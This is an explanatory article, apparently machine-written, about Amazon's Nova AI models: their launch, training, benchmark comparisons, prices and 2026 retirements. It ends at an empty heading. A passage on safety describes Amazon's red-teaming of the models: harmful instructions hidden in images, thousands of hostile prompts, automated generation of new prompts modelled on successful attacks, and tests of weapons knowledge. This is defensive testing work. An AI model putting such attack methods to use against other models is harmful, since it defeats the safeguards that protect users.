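# Amazon's Nova AI models, from their launch in 2024 to their retirement in 2026

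## What is Amazon Nova, and why did Amazon build it?

Amazon Nova is a family of artificial intelligence models that Amazon developed and launched in December 2024. Most of the models take text, images or video as input and produce text. Others hold spoken conversations, and two early models made images and short video clips. Amazon sells them mainly to businesses and software developers through its cloud computing arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS). A second generation, Nova 2, followed in December 2025. During 2026, Amazon retired four of the first-generation models and moved its main model-building effort to a new team. When that team released a model on December 1, 2026, Amazon dropped the Nova name and called the model Ergo (Amazon, 2026).

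### Foundation models, tokens and reasoning

Each Nova model is a foundation model, a large model that its makers train on a very broad collection of data and other people adapt to many different jobs. Glover writes in *What Is Amazon Nova?* that it is called a "foundation" model because other people build products on it. A retailer might build a customer service assistant on the same model that a bank uses to pull figures out of contracts, and neither company has to train a model from scratch.

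Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often parts of words. A short common word is usually one token, while a long or rare word is usually several. Providers charge customers by the token, usually at a higher price for the tokens the model writes than for the tokens the customer sends.

A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once, including the question, any attached documents and the conversation so far. For Nova Pro, one of the first Nova models, the limit is 300,000 tokens according to AWS's *Nova Pro* model card, or roughly the length of two or three novels. A customer with more material has to cut it or submit it in parts.

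A multimodal model handles more than one kind of data, but the kinds it accepts may differ from the kinds it produces. Nova Pro can take video as input but responds only in text. Nova Reel generated video but could not accept it as input.

Developers train reasoning models to work through intermediate steps before answering. Amazon calls this "extended thinking" in Nova 2. The extra steps use more tokens, which makes answers slower and more expensive. This can be worthwhile for hard problems but is mostly wasteful for simple ones. Reasoning is off by default in Nova 2 Lite, but customers can turn it on, and AWS's *Nova 2 Lite* card lists three levels of effort.

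### Amazon Bedrock

Customers use Nova over the internet rather than downloading it. They open an AWS account and send requests to Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that rents out access to models. A request contains the name of the model, the customer's text or files, and settings such as a limit on the length of the reply. Bedrock runs the model in an Amazon data centre and sends back the answer, and AWS bills the account for the tokens used. Customers can pay more for the fastest responses or less for slower ones.

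Amazon's own models are a small part of what Bedrock offers. In its launch announcement for Nova, Amazon described the service as a way to reach models from leading AI companies through a single API, a standard format for requests from a customer's software. According to Glover, the other suppliers at that time were AI21, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Mistral AI and Stability AI. OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini were absent. The range has grown a lot since. The November 2026 version of AWS's *Regional availability by models* included recent Claude models from Anthropic, such as Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and AWS's *Model lifecycle* covered an OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

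This arrangement made Nova easy to try but also easy to reject. A developer could send the same question to Nova and Claude from one account, compare the answers and the bills, and keep whichever did better. Switching later meant changing the model's name in the code and testing again. Amazon got paid either way, which was one reason outsiders wondered why it had built its own models.

### Titan, Alexa and the AGI organisation

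Nova was Amazon's second family of general-purpose models, after Titan, which Amazon announced with Bedrock in April 2023. Titan included text generators, an image generator and embedding models, which turn a text or a picture into a list of numbers so that software can search for other items with a similar meaning.

After Amazon released its Titan models, it was still unclear whether the company could compete. Goldman (2024), in *Amazon’s new Nova models are part of its master plan*, described nearly two years of speculation about when, or even if, Amazon would launch a competitive family of models. Titan's text models had been on sale for about half of that time. AWS began retiring them soon after Nova launched. It closed Titan Text Large to new customers in February 2025 and removed it that October, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle* as it stood in May 2026. By November 2026, only embedding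 models still had the Titan name.

Amazon's best-known AI product, the Alexa voice assistant in its Echo speakers, dates from 2014. Alexa originally ran on narrower software that matched spoken requests to tasks it could perform. That design looked outdated after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and Amazon began rebuilding Alexa around large language models. Goldman, who had reported on the effort in June 2024, called it a "long, less-than-successful slog".

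In 2023 Amazon moved its work on large models into a new division, the AGI organisation, under Rohit Prasad, who had been Alexa's head scientist. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. That was the ambition, but the division built Nova, a set of commercial models for fairly ordinary business tasks. Prasad told Goldman that he meant the name Nova to signal a very different generation of models, which reads like a comment on Titan.

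### The launch at re:Invent

Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announced Nova on December 3, 2024, at re:Invent, AWS's annual conference in Las Vegas. Jassy had run AWS before becoming CEO in 2021, and this was his first appearance on the conference stage in three years, as SiliconANGLE's *Scaling up* (2024) noted.

He presented six models, five of which customers could use that day. AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova foundation models available today in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) lists these as Micro, Lite and Pro, in rising order of capability, plus the image generator Canvas and the video generator Reel. The sixth, Premier, was to be the most capable, and Amazon also intended it as a "teacher" whose outputs customers could use to train smaller, cheaper models. Amazon promised Premier for the first quarter of 2025 but released it on April 30.

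Amazon promised two further models for 2025. One would respond to speech with speech, and Amazon released it in April as Nova Sonic. The other was an "any-to-any" model that would accept and produce text, images, audio and video. Nova 2 Omni, which Amazon showed that December, came close to accepting all four, but SiliconANGLE (2025) listed only text and images as its outputs.

Jassy told the audience that Amazon had developed the models for its own use. GeekWire reported that they had improved a great deal over the previous four or five months, and Amazon reasoned that if its own teams found them useful, customers probably would too. Amazon quoted Prasad as saying that the company had about 1,000 generative AI applications in progress, and that Nova was meant to address problems their developers kept having, including slow responses, cost, and answers that strayed from the facts supplied.

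### Why build models while selling Claude?

Amazon had by then invested $8 billion in Anthropic, half of it announced days before the conference. Anthropic had agreed to train and run its models on AWS and on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. Amazon already had a close partner with strong models, which raised the question of why it needed its own when they were at best similar.

Jassy's answer, as Goldman reported it, was a set of lessons from inside Amazon. One was that cost matters. When a company moves an AI application from a trial to daily use by millions of people, the price of each request starts to determine whether the application is worth running. Another was that a capable model is not enough, because users also notice latency, the wait before an answer arrives. The last was that developers want a choice of models. Amazon's developers used Claude heavily, but they also used Meta's Llama,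 Mistral's models and models built at Amazon, which surprised Jassy at first. He concluded that "there is never going to be one tool to rule the world". He said in the same speech that the rebuilt Alexa would also draw on several models, according to Constellation Research's *AWS launches Amazon Nova foundation models in commoditization play*.

Choice is the weakest of these reasons for building Nova, because Amazon could have offered more models on Bedrock by signing up more suppliers, as it later did, without training its own. Cost is a stronger reason, since AWS has long competed on low prices and can cut a model's price much further when it owns the model and designs the chips. Speed is related to cost, as Jassy expected tight integration with AWS's own systems to improve both.

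Prasad gave Goldman a more specific reason when she asked why Amazon had not simply turned to Anthropic for new models. He said Amazon had urgent internal needs that, as far as he knew, Anthropic did not serve. The Prime Video team wanted to produce recaps of past seasons, which requires a model that can follow video, and the advertising business wanted to generate video. These needs account well for Reel and for the video input in Lite and Pro, but they don't explain Micro, a text-only model in a field where Anthropic and several others already had products.

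Amazon probably also wanted independence from Anthropic, though the evidence for this is an outsider's interpretation. Goldman wrote that Amazon did not want to be beholden to Anthropic or any other third party. Jassy and Prasad did not put it that way in the reasons she reported, but they would have had little reason to do so publicly when Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic.

Analysts saw a familiar AWS strategy in Nova. Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter *Stratechery*, argued that Amazon was betting on AI becoming a commodity, something customers buy on price and convenience because the differences between suppliers no longer matter much. Constellation Research read the launch the same way. If the bet was right, Nova could succeed by being cheap and good enough, without being the best model on Bedrock. Goldman also reported the objection that developers who need reliable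 applications put performance ahead of price, and that a cheap model that fails too often saves them nothing.

### The members of the family

Amazon added to the range twice in 2025: Sonic and Premier in April, then Nova 2 at the next re:Invent in December.

| Model | Inputs | Outputs | Launch | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Micro | Text | Text | December 3, 2024 | Active |
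| Nova Lite | Text, images, video | Text | December 3, 2024 | Active |
| Nova Pro | Text, images, video | Text | December 3, 2024 | Active |
| Nova Canvas | Text, images | Images | December 3, 2024 | Retired September 2026 |
| Nova Reel | Text, images | Video | December 3, 2024 | Retired September 2026 |
| Nova Sonic | Speech | Speech, text | April 8, 2025 | Retired September 2026 |
| Nova Premier | Text, images, video | Text | April 30, 2025 | Retired September 2026 |
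| Nova 2 Lite | Text, images, video | Text | December 2, 2025 | Active |
| Nova 2 Sonic | Speech, text | Speech, text | December 2, 2025 | Active |
| Nova 2 Pro | Multimodal, including images and video | Text | December 2, 2025 (preview) | No general release |
| Nova 2 Omni | Text, images, video, speech | Text, images | December 2, 2025 (preview) | No general release |

AWS calls a model "active" while it is on normal sale. In early November 2026, AWS had set no retirement date for any of the five active models, and it normally gives at least six months' notice. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* listed Canvas, Reel and the first Sonic among the models it had already removed. Premier was not on that list, but the retirement date on AWS's *Nova Premier* card, September 14, had passed, and AWS no longer listed the model as available in any region.

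The launch dates come from Amazon's announcements and sometimes differ from those on AWS's model cards. The card for Premier lists October 31, 2025, but AWS's *Amazon Nova Premier, our most capable model for complex tasks* (2025) announced that the model was generally available six months earlier.

The status of the two preview models, Nova 2 Pro and Omni, is less clear. These were early versions open only to selected customers, those of Nova Forge, an AWS service for building custom models on top of Nova. systems-analysis.ru's *Nova (Amazon)*, a reference page with no connection to Amazon, still listed both as in preview in mid-2026, but neither was in AWS's list of available models that November. Amazon had announced no shutdown date for Omni as of July, but had reportedly cut back its development, according to eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life*.

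Amazon has also used the Nova name for products outside this group. Nova Act, introduced in March 2025, operates a web browser for the user, and Nova Multimodal Embeddings does the same kind of work as the remaining Titan models. Amazon was still updating at least one part of the line in late 2026. AWS's November list included a newer speech model, Nova 2.5 Sonic, available in the same four regions as Nova 2 Sonic.

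## What could the first Nova text models do?

When they launched in December 2024, Nova Micro, Lite and Pro could summarise and translate documents, answer questions, write code and work out when to call a customer's other software. Lite and Pro could also interpret images and video. Most of what outsiders know about the three models comes from Amazon's technical report, *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), which outlines how Amazon trained them and gives their scores on about two dozen tests. The scores and the rival models they are compared with date from late 2024.

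### Training

All three models use the Transformer architecture, the design behind almost every modern language model, which predicts the next token by weighing the input tokens against one another. Amazon disclosed little else about their structure. *Competitive Performance, Competitive Prices*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that Amazon had not given parameter counts, the usual measure of a model's size. DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board. Without parameter counts, outsiders could not tell whether Nova's prices were low because the models were small or because Amazon accepted a thin margin.

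Amazon first trained the models on a large mixture of text and other media, a stage called pretraining. It said the data came from licensed, proprietary, open-source and publicly available sources, but did not name the datasets or give their size. The data covered more than 200 languages, with an emphasis on 15, including English, Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Simplified Chinese.

A pretrained model can continue a text but is not yet good at following instructions. Amazon next used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on instructions paired with good responses. It also collected people's preferences between responses and trained a reward model to predict them. Proximal Policy Optimization was one of the methods Amazon then used. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model in small steps towards answers that score well. Another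 method, Direct Preference Optimization, needs no reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Amazon trained the Nova family on its own first-generation Trainium chips and on Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. It ran the same training on both companies' hardware to check that the models performed equally well. Amazon's partial reliance on Nvidia qualifies the argument that it could sell Nova cheaply because it designed its own chips. The technical report does not give the share of training done on each company's chips.

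### Text, documents, images and video

Micro had a context window of 128,000 tokens. Lite and Pro each had 300,000, which could include images, PDF documents or about 30 minutes of video. AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova foundation models* put the larger limit at more than 15,000 lines of computer code. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that this was more than OpenAI's models or the standard version of Claude could take, but far less than the two million tokens Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted. His *First impressions of the new Amazon Nova LLMs* (2024) also noted that Gemini and Nova were the only models from the main providers that accepted video at the time.

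The Nova models processed a video as a series of pictures, without its soundtrack. This was a serious limitation for Prime Video's season recaps, which Prasad had given as a reason for building Nova, because dialogue carries much of the plot of a television drama. The models would also need the script or subtitles as text.

### Safety training and red-teaming

Amazon addressed safety at several stages of training. It wrote demonstrations of acceptable responses in multiple languages, for single questions and longer conversations, and trained a separate reward model on its safety objectives. It also built two filters that run alongside Nova. One checks each request for illegal or malicious material and attempts to get around the model's training, and the other checks the reply. Amazon can respond to a new kind of attack faster by changing a filter than by retraining the model.

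To find weaknesses, Amazon used red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce something prohibited. Its staff developed more than 300 techniques, such as hiding harmful instructions inside an innocent-looking picture. An outside firm, ActiveFence, wrote more than 9,700 hostile prompts in 20 categories. Amazon also automated part of the work by having a language model write new prompts similar to ones that had succeeded. The new prompts that worked became examples for the next round.

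Specialists tested whether the models could help someone build a weapon. Deloitte asked 30 questions about biology and judged how accurate the answers were and how useful they would be to an attacker. A research group at Carnegie Mellon University tested the models' knowledge of 39 hazardous chemicals. Nemesys Insights, a firm that assesses national security risks, had eight experts work in two teams on two scenarios: an attack with radioactive cobalt-60 and the smuggling of highly enriched uranium.

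Amazon published almost no results from this testing. Its technical report does not give the share of ActiveFence's prompts that succeeded or state whether Nova improved the Nemesys teams' plans. The report shows that Amazon made a substantial effort, but a customer could not use it to compare Nova's safety with Claude's or GPT-4o's. Deloitte was also not a wholly independent tester, since Amazon's launch press release quoted it as a strategic AWS partner committed to offering AI services to its clients.

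Amazon watermarked only the output of its image and video models, Canvas and Reel, and described no equivalent for text. The invisible mark was designed to survive changes such as resizing and flipping, and Amazon promised a public tool for detecting it.

### How Amazon scored its rivals

Amazon compared Nova with Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 and Meta's Llama. Amazon tested Nova itself. For rival models, it used the highest score the maker had published. If there was no published score, Amazon ran the test itself, using Bedrock for Claude and Llama and the makers' own paid services for GPT-4o and Gemini. An asterisk in the table below marks a rival's score that Amazon measured. All figures are percentages.

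| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | Graduate science (GPQA) | Competition maths (MATH) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Python coding (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nova Pro** | 85.9 | 46.9 | 76.6 | 92.1 | 89.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 89.3 | 58.0* | 78.3 | 90.2 | 93.7 |
| GPT-4o | 88.7 | 48.4* | 76.6 | 89.8* | 90.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85.9 | 55.1* | 86.5 | 91.7* | 87.8* |
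| **Nova Lite** | 80.5 | 42.0 | 73.3 | 89.7 | 85.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 80.3 | 37.5* | 69.4 | 85.9 | 88.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.0 | 41.7* | 70.2 | 87.4* | 87.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 78.9 | 45.1* | 77.9 | 91.6* | 81.1* |
| **Nova Micro** | 77.6 | 40.0 | 69.3 | 87.2 | 81.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 68.1 | 33.5* | 58.7 | 86.1* | 81.1* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.0 | 30.4 | 51.9 | 85.0* | 72.6 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from law to physics. GPQA consists of biology, physics and chemistry questions that specialists wrote to be hard to answer even with a search engine. IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as using a certain word at least three times.

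The test conditions differed. Google's MMLU score came from a test with five worked examples in the prompt, while Nova's came from one with none. On a chart-reading test, the rivals reasoned step by step and Nova answered directly. Both differences probably helped the rivals, so there is no sign here that Amazon set the conditions in its own favour, although it did choose which tests to report.

For the launch, Amazon (2024) turned the results into tallies. Nova Pro was "equal or better" on 17 of 20 tests against GPT-4o, 16 of 21 against Gemini 1.5 Pro and 9 of 20 against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A footnote defined "equal": two models were equal if their 95% confidence intervals overlapped. Amazon calculated the interval around a score S on a test with N questions as

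S ± 1.96 × √(S × (1 − S) / N)

Nova Pro solved 89% of the 164 problems in HumanEval, which gives an interval of roughly 84% to 94%. Claude's interval was 90% to 97%. Because the intervals overlap, the gap of almost five points between the models' scores counts as a tie.

The rule is even more lenient on GPQA, where Nova Pro counts as equal to Gemini 1.5 Pro despite scoring eight points lower, because the intervals just overlap. Small tests have wide intervals, so "equal or better" includes some results in which Nova was probably worse. Even under this rule, Nova Pro scored worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 11 of 20 tests.

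### Where Nova did well and badly

The smaller models had the most convincing results. Micro was far ahead of Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B and Llama 3.1 8B in general knowledge and mathematics. Lite matched or beat Claude 3.5 Haiku on most tests. It also came close to Pro, for example scoring 94.5% on grade-school arithmetic problems, compared with Pro's 94.8%.

Nova Pro was roughly level with GPT-4o on text but weaker on the hardest questions. Claude beat it by 11 points on GPQA, and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat it by 10 points in competition mathematics. Nova Pro also scored below all three models on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, with 61.7% to Claude's 70.4%. It did better on more routine business material, practically tying with Claude on FinQA, which asks for calculations from companies' earnings reports (77.2% to Claude's 77.3%).

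Pro was also good at using tools, but it often called one when it shouldn't have. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard gives a model a request and a set of software functions, and checks whether it calls the right one with the right values. Pro scored 68.4% overall, just behind GPT-4o's 68.9% and ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro's 59.8%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 61.3%, but the leaderboard then had only its June version. For some requests, none of the functions fit and the model should call nothing. Pro got 65.1% of these right, and GPT-4o got 82.9%. Pro called a function in about a third of these cases, which in some software could mean issuing a refund or changing a booking by mistake.

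Nova Pro and Lite had the highest scores in Amazon's comparison on LVBench, a set of 1,549 questions about 99 long YouTube videos, though both got most of the questions wrong. Pro answered 41.6% correctly and Lite 40.4%, compared with 33.1% for an earlier version of Gemini 1.5 Pro and 30.8% for GPT-4o. Amazon took the Gemini and GPT-4o scores from the benchmark's leaderboard. On EgoSchema, another video test, Pro (72.1%) and Lite (71.4%) were about level with Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which both scored 72.2%.

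To test the models on long texts, Amazon hid a piece of information in inputs ranging from 32,000 tokens to each model's limit. It reported that the models found the information reliably wherever it was placed, but gave no scores for rival models. On SQuALITY, a test of summarising long stories, Pro scored 19.8 and the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 13.4. The margins of error, 8.7 and 7.5 points, were too wide to show which model was better, though DeepLearning.AI counted the test as a win for Nova in its article.

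### Speed and price

Amazon reported speeds measured by Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models. Pro generated 100 tokens a second, well ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 57 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's 58 but behind GPT-4o's 163. Lite generated 157, compared with 190 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. In its press release, Amazon called Micro's 210 tokens a second "industry-leading", but its technical report lists Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B at 283. Amazon also claimed more narrowly in the release that each Nova model was the fastest in its class on Bedrock, which did not offer Gemini or GPT-4o.

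Willison converted the launch prices to cents per million tokens, and the table below gives them in dollars. Its last column shows what a company would pay each month for one million requests, each with 1,000 input tokens and a 200-token reply. The requests might come from a customer service tool that reads about a page of text and writes a paragraph in response.

| Model | Input price | Output price | Monthly cost |
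|---|---|---|---|
| **Nova Micro** | $0.035 | $0.14 | $63 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | $0.0375 | $0.15 | $67.50 |
| **Nova Lite** | $0.06 | $0.24 | $108 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.075 | $0.30 | $135 |
| GPT-4o mini | $0.15 | $0.60 | $270 |
| **Nova Pro** | $0.80 | $3.20 | $1,440 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $0.80 | $4.00 | $1,600 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $1.25 | $5.00 | $2,250 |
| GPT-4o | $2.50 | $10.00 | $4,500 |
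| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $3.00 | $15.00 | $6,000 |

The requests add up to 1,000 million input tokens and 200 million output tokens. On Nova Pro, the input costs 1,000 × $0.80 = $800 and the output 200 × $3.20 = $640, for a total of $1,440. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the input and output cost $3,000 each, for a total of $6,000. Switching from Claude to Nova Pro would have saved the company 76%, or about $55,000 a year.

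These sums assume that every model divides the same text into the same number of tokens. Willison warned that models count tokens differently, especially for images and video, so the real differences could be larger or smaller. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Prices Tumble*, Google also charged double for Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash when a prompt was longer than 128,000 tokens. This made Nova relatively cheaper for very long documents.

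### Was it "frontier intelligence and industry-leading price performance"?

Amazon used this phrase in the title of its press release. To support the part about price, it claimed that each model cost at least 75% less than the best model of its class on Bedrock. This was about right for Pro, which was 73% cheaper than Claude 3.5 Sonnet for input and 79% cheaper for output. Customers saved at least 75% overall if they received at least one token for every eleven they sent.

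The claim is harder to support for Micro. Amazon's press release compared Micro with one model on Bedrock, Llama 3.1 8B, which DeepLearning.AI's article listed at $0.10 per million tokens for both input and output. At that price, Micro was 65% cheaper for input but 40% more expensive for output. However, Llama has open weights, so different companies sold access to it at different prices, and Amazon did not name the model it meant.

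Some coverage of Amazon's price claim left out the words "in Amazon Bedrock". Goldman reported that the Nova models were 75% cheaper than the industry's top-performing competitors, which was wrong for the industry as a whole. Nova Pro cost 68% less than GPT-4o and 36% less than Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Nova Micro cost only 7% less than Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B.

The price-performance claim was hardest to defend against Google's models. Gemini 1.5 Flash cost less than a tenth as much as Nova Pro. It scored slightly higher in competition mathematics, was within two points on GPQA and instruction-following, and was seven points behind on general knowledge. A developer with mathematical or scientific questions had little reason to pay for Pro. Lite was closer to Flash in price, at 20% cheaper, but scored lower on three of the five tests in the table above. In its press release, Amazon compared Lite with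 the smaller Flash-8B instead.

"Frontier intelligence" was an exaggeration for the models on sale at launch. Nova Pro was close to GPT-4o, which was no longer OpenAI's best model. OpenAI had already released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and the full o1 came out two days after Nova. Amazon's tables included no reasoning models. Amazon was still training Premier, its planned top model.

Shaown Nandi, an AWS technology director, made more modest claims than the press release. "We're not saying our models are better than everyone else's", he said in Digiday's *Amazon's new Nova models boost AI model efficiency, accuracy and variety*. He described them as different, with interesting prices.

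### First reactions

Willison tried the models the day after the launch and thought they competed mainly with Gemini. Nova Lite described a photograph of pelicans for 0.0136 cents, and he calculated that captioning all 67,771 pictures in his personal library would cost $9.21. Nova Pro wrote a correct program for loading a spreadsheet file into a database. But when he asked it to convert a very long US military budget document into formatted text, it stopped at around page 9 and missed some of the tables. His sharpest complaint was about AWS, where getting access to the models took 17 steps. Overall he was impressed, and suggested that Amazon might have earned a place among the top model providers.

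In *Olympus has dropped (aka, Amazon Nova Micro|Lite|Pro|Premier|Canvas|Reel)* (2024), AI News, a daily newsletter for AI developers, called Nova a much more serious contender than Titan and described its combination of price and ability as "near-frontier". The same issue included a dissent from AI entrepreneur Bindu Reddy, who pointed out that Nova had scored below a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on LiveBench, an independent set of tests. That part of the newsletter was an AI-written summary of Twitter posts and did not specify which Nova model she meant.

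Artificial Analysis ranked models using tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and coding. On December 16, 2024, Nova Pro had about 75 points, behind o1 with 90 and also behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Google's new Gemini 2.0 Flash. The firm estimates Nova Pro's score on its later, harder Intelligence Index at 7, which is low even among models that do not use reasoning.

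## What was Nova Premier for?

Amazon intended Nova Premier to handle requests that were too hard or too long for Nova Pro, and to serve as a teacher for the smaller Nova models. Amazon released it on April 30, 2025, a month later than promised, and retired it in September 2026.

### Launch, limits and price

Premier accepted text, images and video and replied in text. Like Nova Pro, it could not process a video's soundtrack. Its context window of one million tokens was more than three times the size of Nova Pro's. According to the model's technical report (Amazon, 2025), that was enough for documents of more than 400 pages or a 90-minute video. In December 2024, Amazon had promised to support more than two million tokens by early 2025, more than twice what Premier accepted. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which OpenAI and Google had released in the weeks before Premier's launch, also accepted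 a million.

At launch, customers could use Premier in only three AWS regions, all in the United States, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova Premier*. That ruled it out for companies that had to keep their data in Europe.

Nova Premier cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $12.50 per million output tokens, Yeung reported on the day of its release in *AWS Releases Amazon Nova Premier, Its ‘Most Capable Model’ for Complex Task*. That was three to four times as much as Nova Pro and 17% less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The one million customer service requests a month in the earlier example would cost $5,000 with Nova Premier, compared with $1,440 with Nova Pro.

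AWS called Premier the fastest and most cost-effective model of its class on Bedrock. Artificial Analysis's measurements support the claim about speed, with Premier producing 63 tokens a second and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's newer model, producing 42. The claim about cost was again true only among models sold on Bedrock. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI did not sell there, cost $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, or $3,600 a month for the same requests.

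Amazon would not disclose how much computing power, time or data it used to train Premier, according to Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, part of a project that grades AI developers on openness.

### How Premier scored

AWS highlighted three of Premier's scores in its release notice: 87.4% on MMLU, 82.0% on Math500 and 84.6% on CharXiv. MMLU is an exam in 57 subjects. Math500 is a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, and Amazon gave credit only for exactly correct answers. CharXiv has two kinds of questions about charts from scientific papers. Descriptive questions ask for something visible in the chart, such as an axis label, while reasoning questions require the model to compare or combine what the chart shows. The 84.6% was for descriptive questions alone. Premier scored 48.8% on the reasoning questions, which Amazon included in the technical report but not in the notice.

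The table below adds three harder tests. GPQA Diamond is a selection of the most difficult GPQA science questions. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students. In SWE-bench Verified, the model receives a real software project and a description of a fault, and must write a fix.

The scores for Nova, Claude and GPT-4.5 are from Amazon's technical report, and those for the GPT-4.1 models are from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*. Gemini's scores are from TechRepublic's *Google’s Gemini 2.5 Pro is Better at Coding, Math & Science*, and those for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, are from Beebom, a technology news site. All scores are percentages.

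| Model | MMLU | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2025 | Math500 | CharXiv (descriptive / reasoning) | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nova Premier** | 87.4 | 57.1 | 16.0 | 82.0 | 84.6 / 48.8 | 42.4 |
| **Nova Pro** | 85.9 | 50.0 | 5.3 | 76.6 | 70.5 / 40.6 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking off) | 90.1 | 68.0 | 18.0 | 82.2 | 88.7 / 64.2 | 62.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | 91.3 | 71.4 | 30.0 | 88.0 | 90.0 / 55.4 | 38.0 |
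| GPT-4.1 | 90.2 | 66.3 | – | – | 87.9 / 56.7 | 54.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 87.5 | 65.0 | – | – | 88.4 / 56.8 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 84.0 | 86.7 | – | – | 63.8 |
| o3 | – | 83.3 | – | – | – | 69.1 |

Premier was a clear improvement on Nova Pro. It scored higher on 15 of the 16 tests for which Amazon gave both results, and slightly lower on the other, which tested following instructions. It was also good at reading documents. On OCRBench-v2, which tests how well a model reads text, tables and formulas in images, it scored 56.9%, ahead of GPT-4.5 (53.4%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (47.9%).

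AWS said Premier matched or beat other models in its class on about half of the tests. It seems to have used the same rule Amazon used in December, which counts scores with overlapping margins of error as ties. Under that rule, Premier matches or beats Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 8 of 16 tests, including GPQA Diamond, where Claude scored 11 points higher. Premier's score was higher than Claude's on 5 of the 16.

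Amazon's choice of rivals also helped Nova Premier look better. Neowin's *Amazon unveils Nova Premier, its most advanced yet underwhelming model* pointed out that the comparison left out the latest models from OpenAI and Google. The only OpenAI model Amazon included was GPT-4.5. OpenAI had announced on April 14 that it would shut that model down in July, and that GPT-4.1 was the cheaper replacement. Amazon had time to add GPT-4.1, since its table includes function-calling results dated April 25.

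Premier was hardest to justify against GPT-4.1 mini, which matched it on MMLU and scored higher on GPQA Diamond and both parts of CharXiv, although it was much worse at fixing software. OpenAI and Amazon tested their own models with different prompts, so gaps of a few points mean little. GPT-4.1 mini cost $0.40 per million input tokens and $1.60 per million output tokens. At those prices, the requests that cost $5,000 a month on Premier would have cost $720, about a seventh as much.

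Amazon's scores for Premier itself look sound. Design for Online's *Amazon* page republishes Artificial Analysis results of 56.9% on GPQA Diamond, 83.9% on Math500 and 17.3% on AIME 2025, all within two points of Amazon's figures.

### A flagship that was not a reasoning model

AWS's statements on whether Premier was a reasoning model are confusing. The Bedrock model card lists reasoning as "Supported", but at launch AWS compared Premier with the best "non-reasoning models" in the industry. TechTarget's *What Amazon Nova Premier reveals about AI models and agents* also reports that AWS said Premier was not a reasoning model. Artificial Analysis likewise classes it as a model that answers directly.

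The card, which also gets the launch date wrong, is probably either mistaken or using the word "reasoning" loosely. Amazon did prompt Premier to write out its steps on several tests, but most language models can do that when asked. A reasoning model has had extra training, usually by reinforcement learning, that trains it to produce chains of steps that lead to good answers. Amazon described no such training for Premier, and no setting for customers to turn reasoning on.

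By April 2025, most of Amazon's main rivals sold reasoning models. *OpenAI Launches Cost-Effective Alternatives*, a DeepLearning.AI article, traces this to OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, followed within months by DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI (2025) released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, two weeks before Premier. In *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025) wrote that Google would build reasoning into all of its models from then on.

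The gap was widest in mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro's AIME score corresponds to solving 26 of the competition's 30 problems, and Premier's to solving about five. Premier also lacked reasoning, which accounted for two-thirds of the improvement in Amazon's next generation. *Amazon Steps Forward*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that on the version of Artificial Analysis's index in use in December 2025, Premier scored 32, while Nova 2 Pro scored 42 without reasoning and 62 with it.

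A model that answered directly still had advantages. OpenAI charges for a model's hidden reasoning at the same rate as its visible output. Its o4-mini cost $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. For a request with 1,000 input tokens and a 200-token reply, o4-mini became more expensive than Premier once it wrote about 690 tokens of reasoning, and it might write thousands on a hard problem. Premier's cost was easier to predict, and its answers started quickly. But many customers who cared most about speed and cost could use Nova Pro or Lite, which left Premier with the jobs that were too hard for Pro but did not need long reasoning.

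AWS suggested that coordinating other AI agents was one such job. David Menninger, an analyst at the research firm ISG, agreed, telling TechTarget that reasoning was only one way to decide which agent to call. He also thought that nobody in the market did this well yet.

Premier probably lacked reasoning because Amazon did not have a reasoning model ready. Yeung said the omission was deliberate, because Amazon meant Premier for teaching other models and not for direct use. That is hard to reconcile with Amazon selling Premier for direct use from the first day, and with its presenting Nova 2 Pro in December 2025 as both a reasoning model and a teacher.

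### How distillation works

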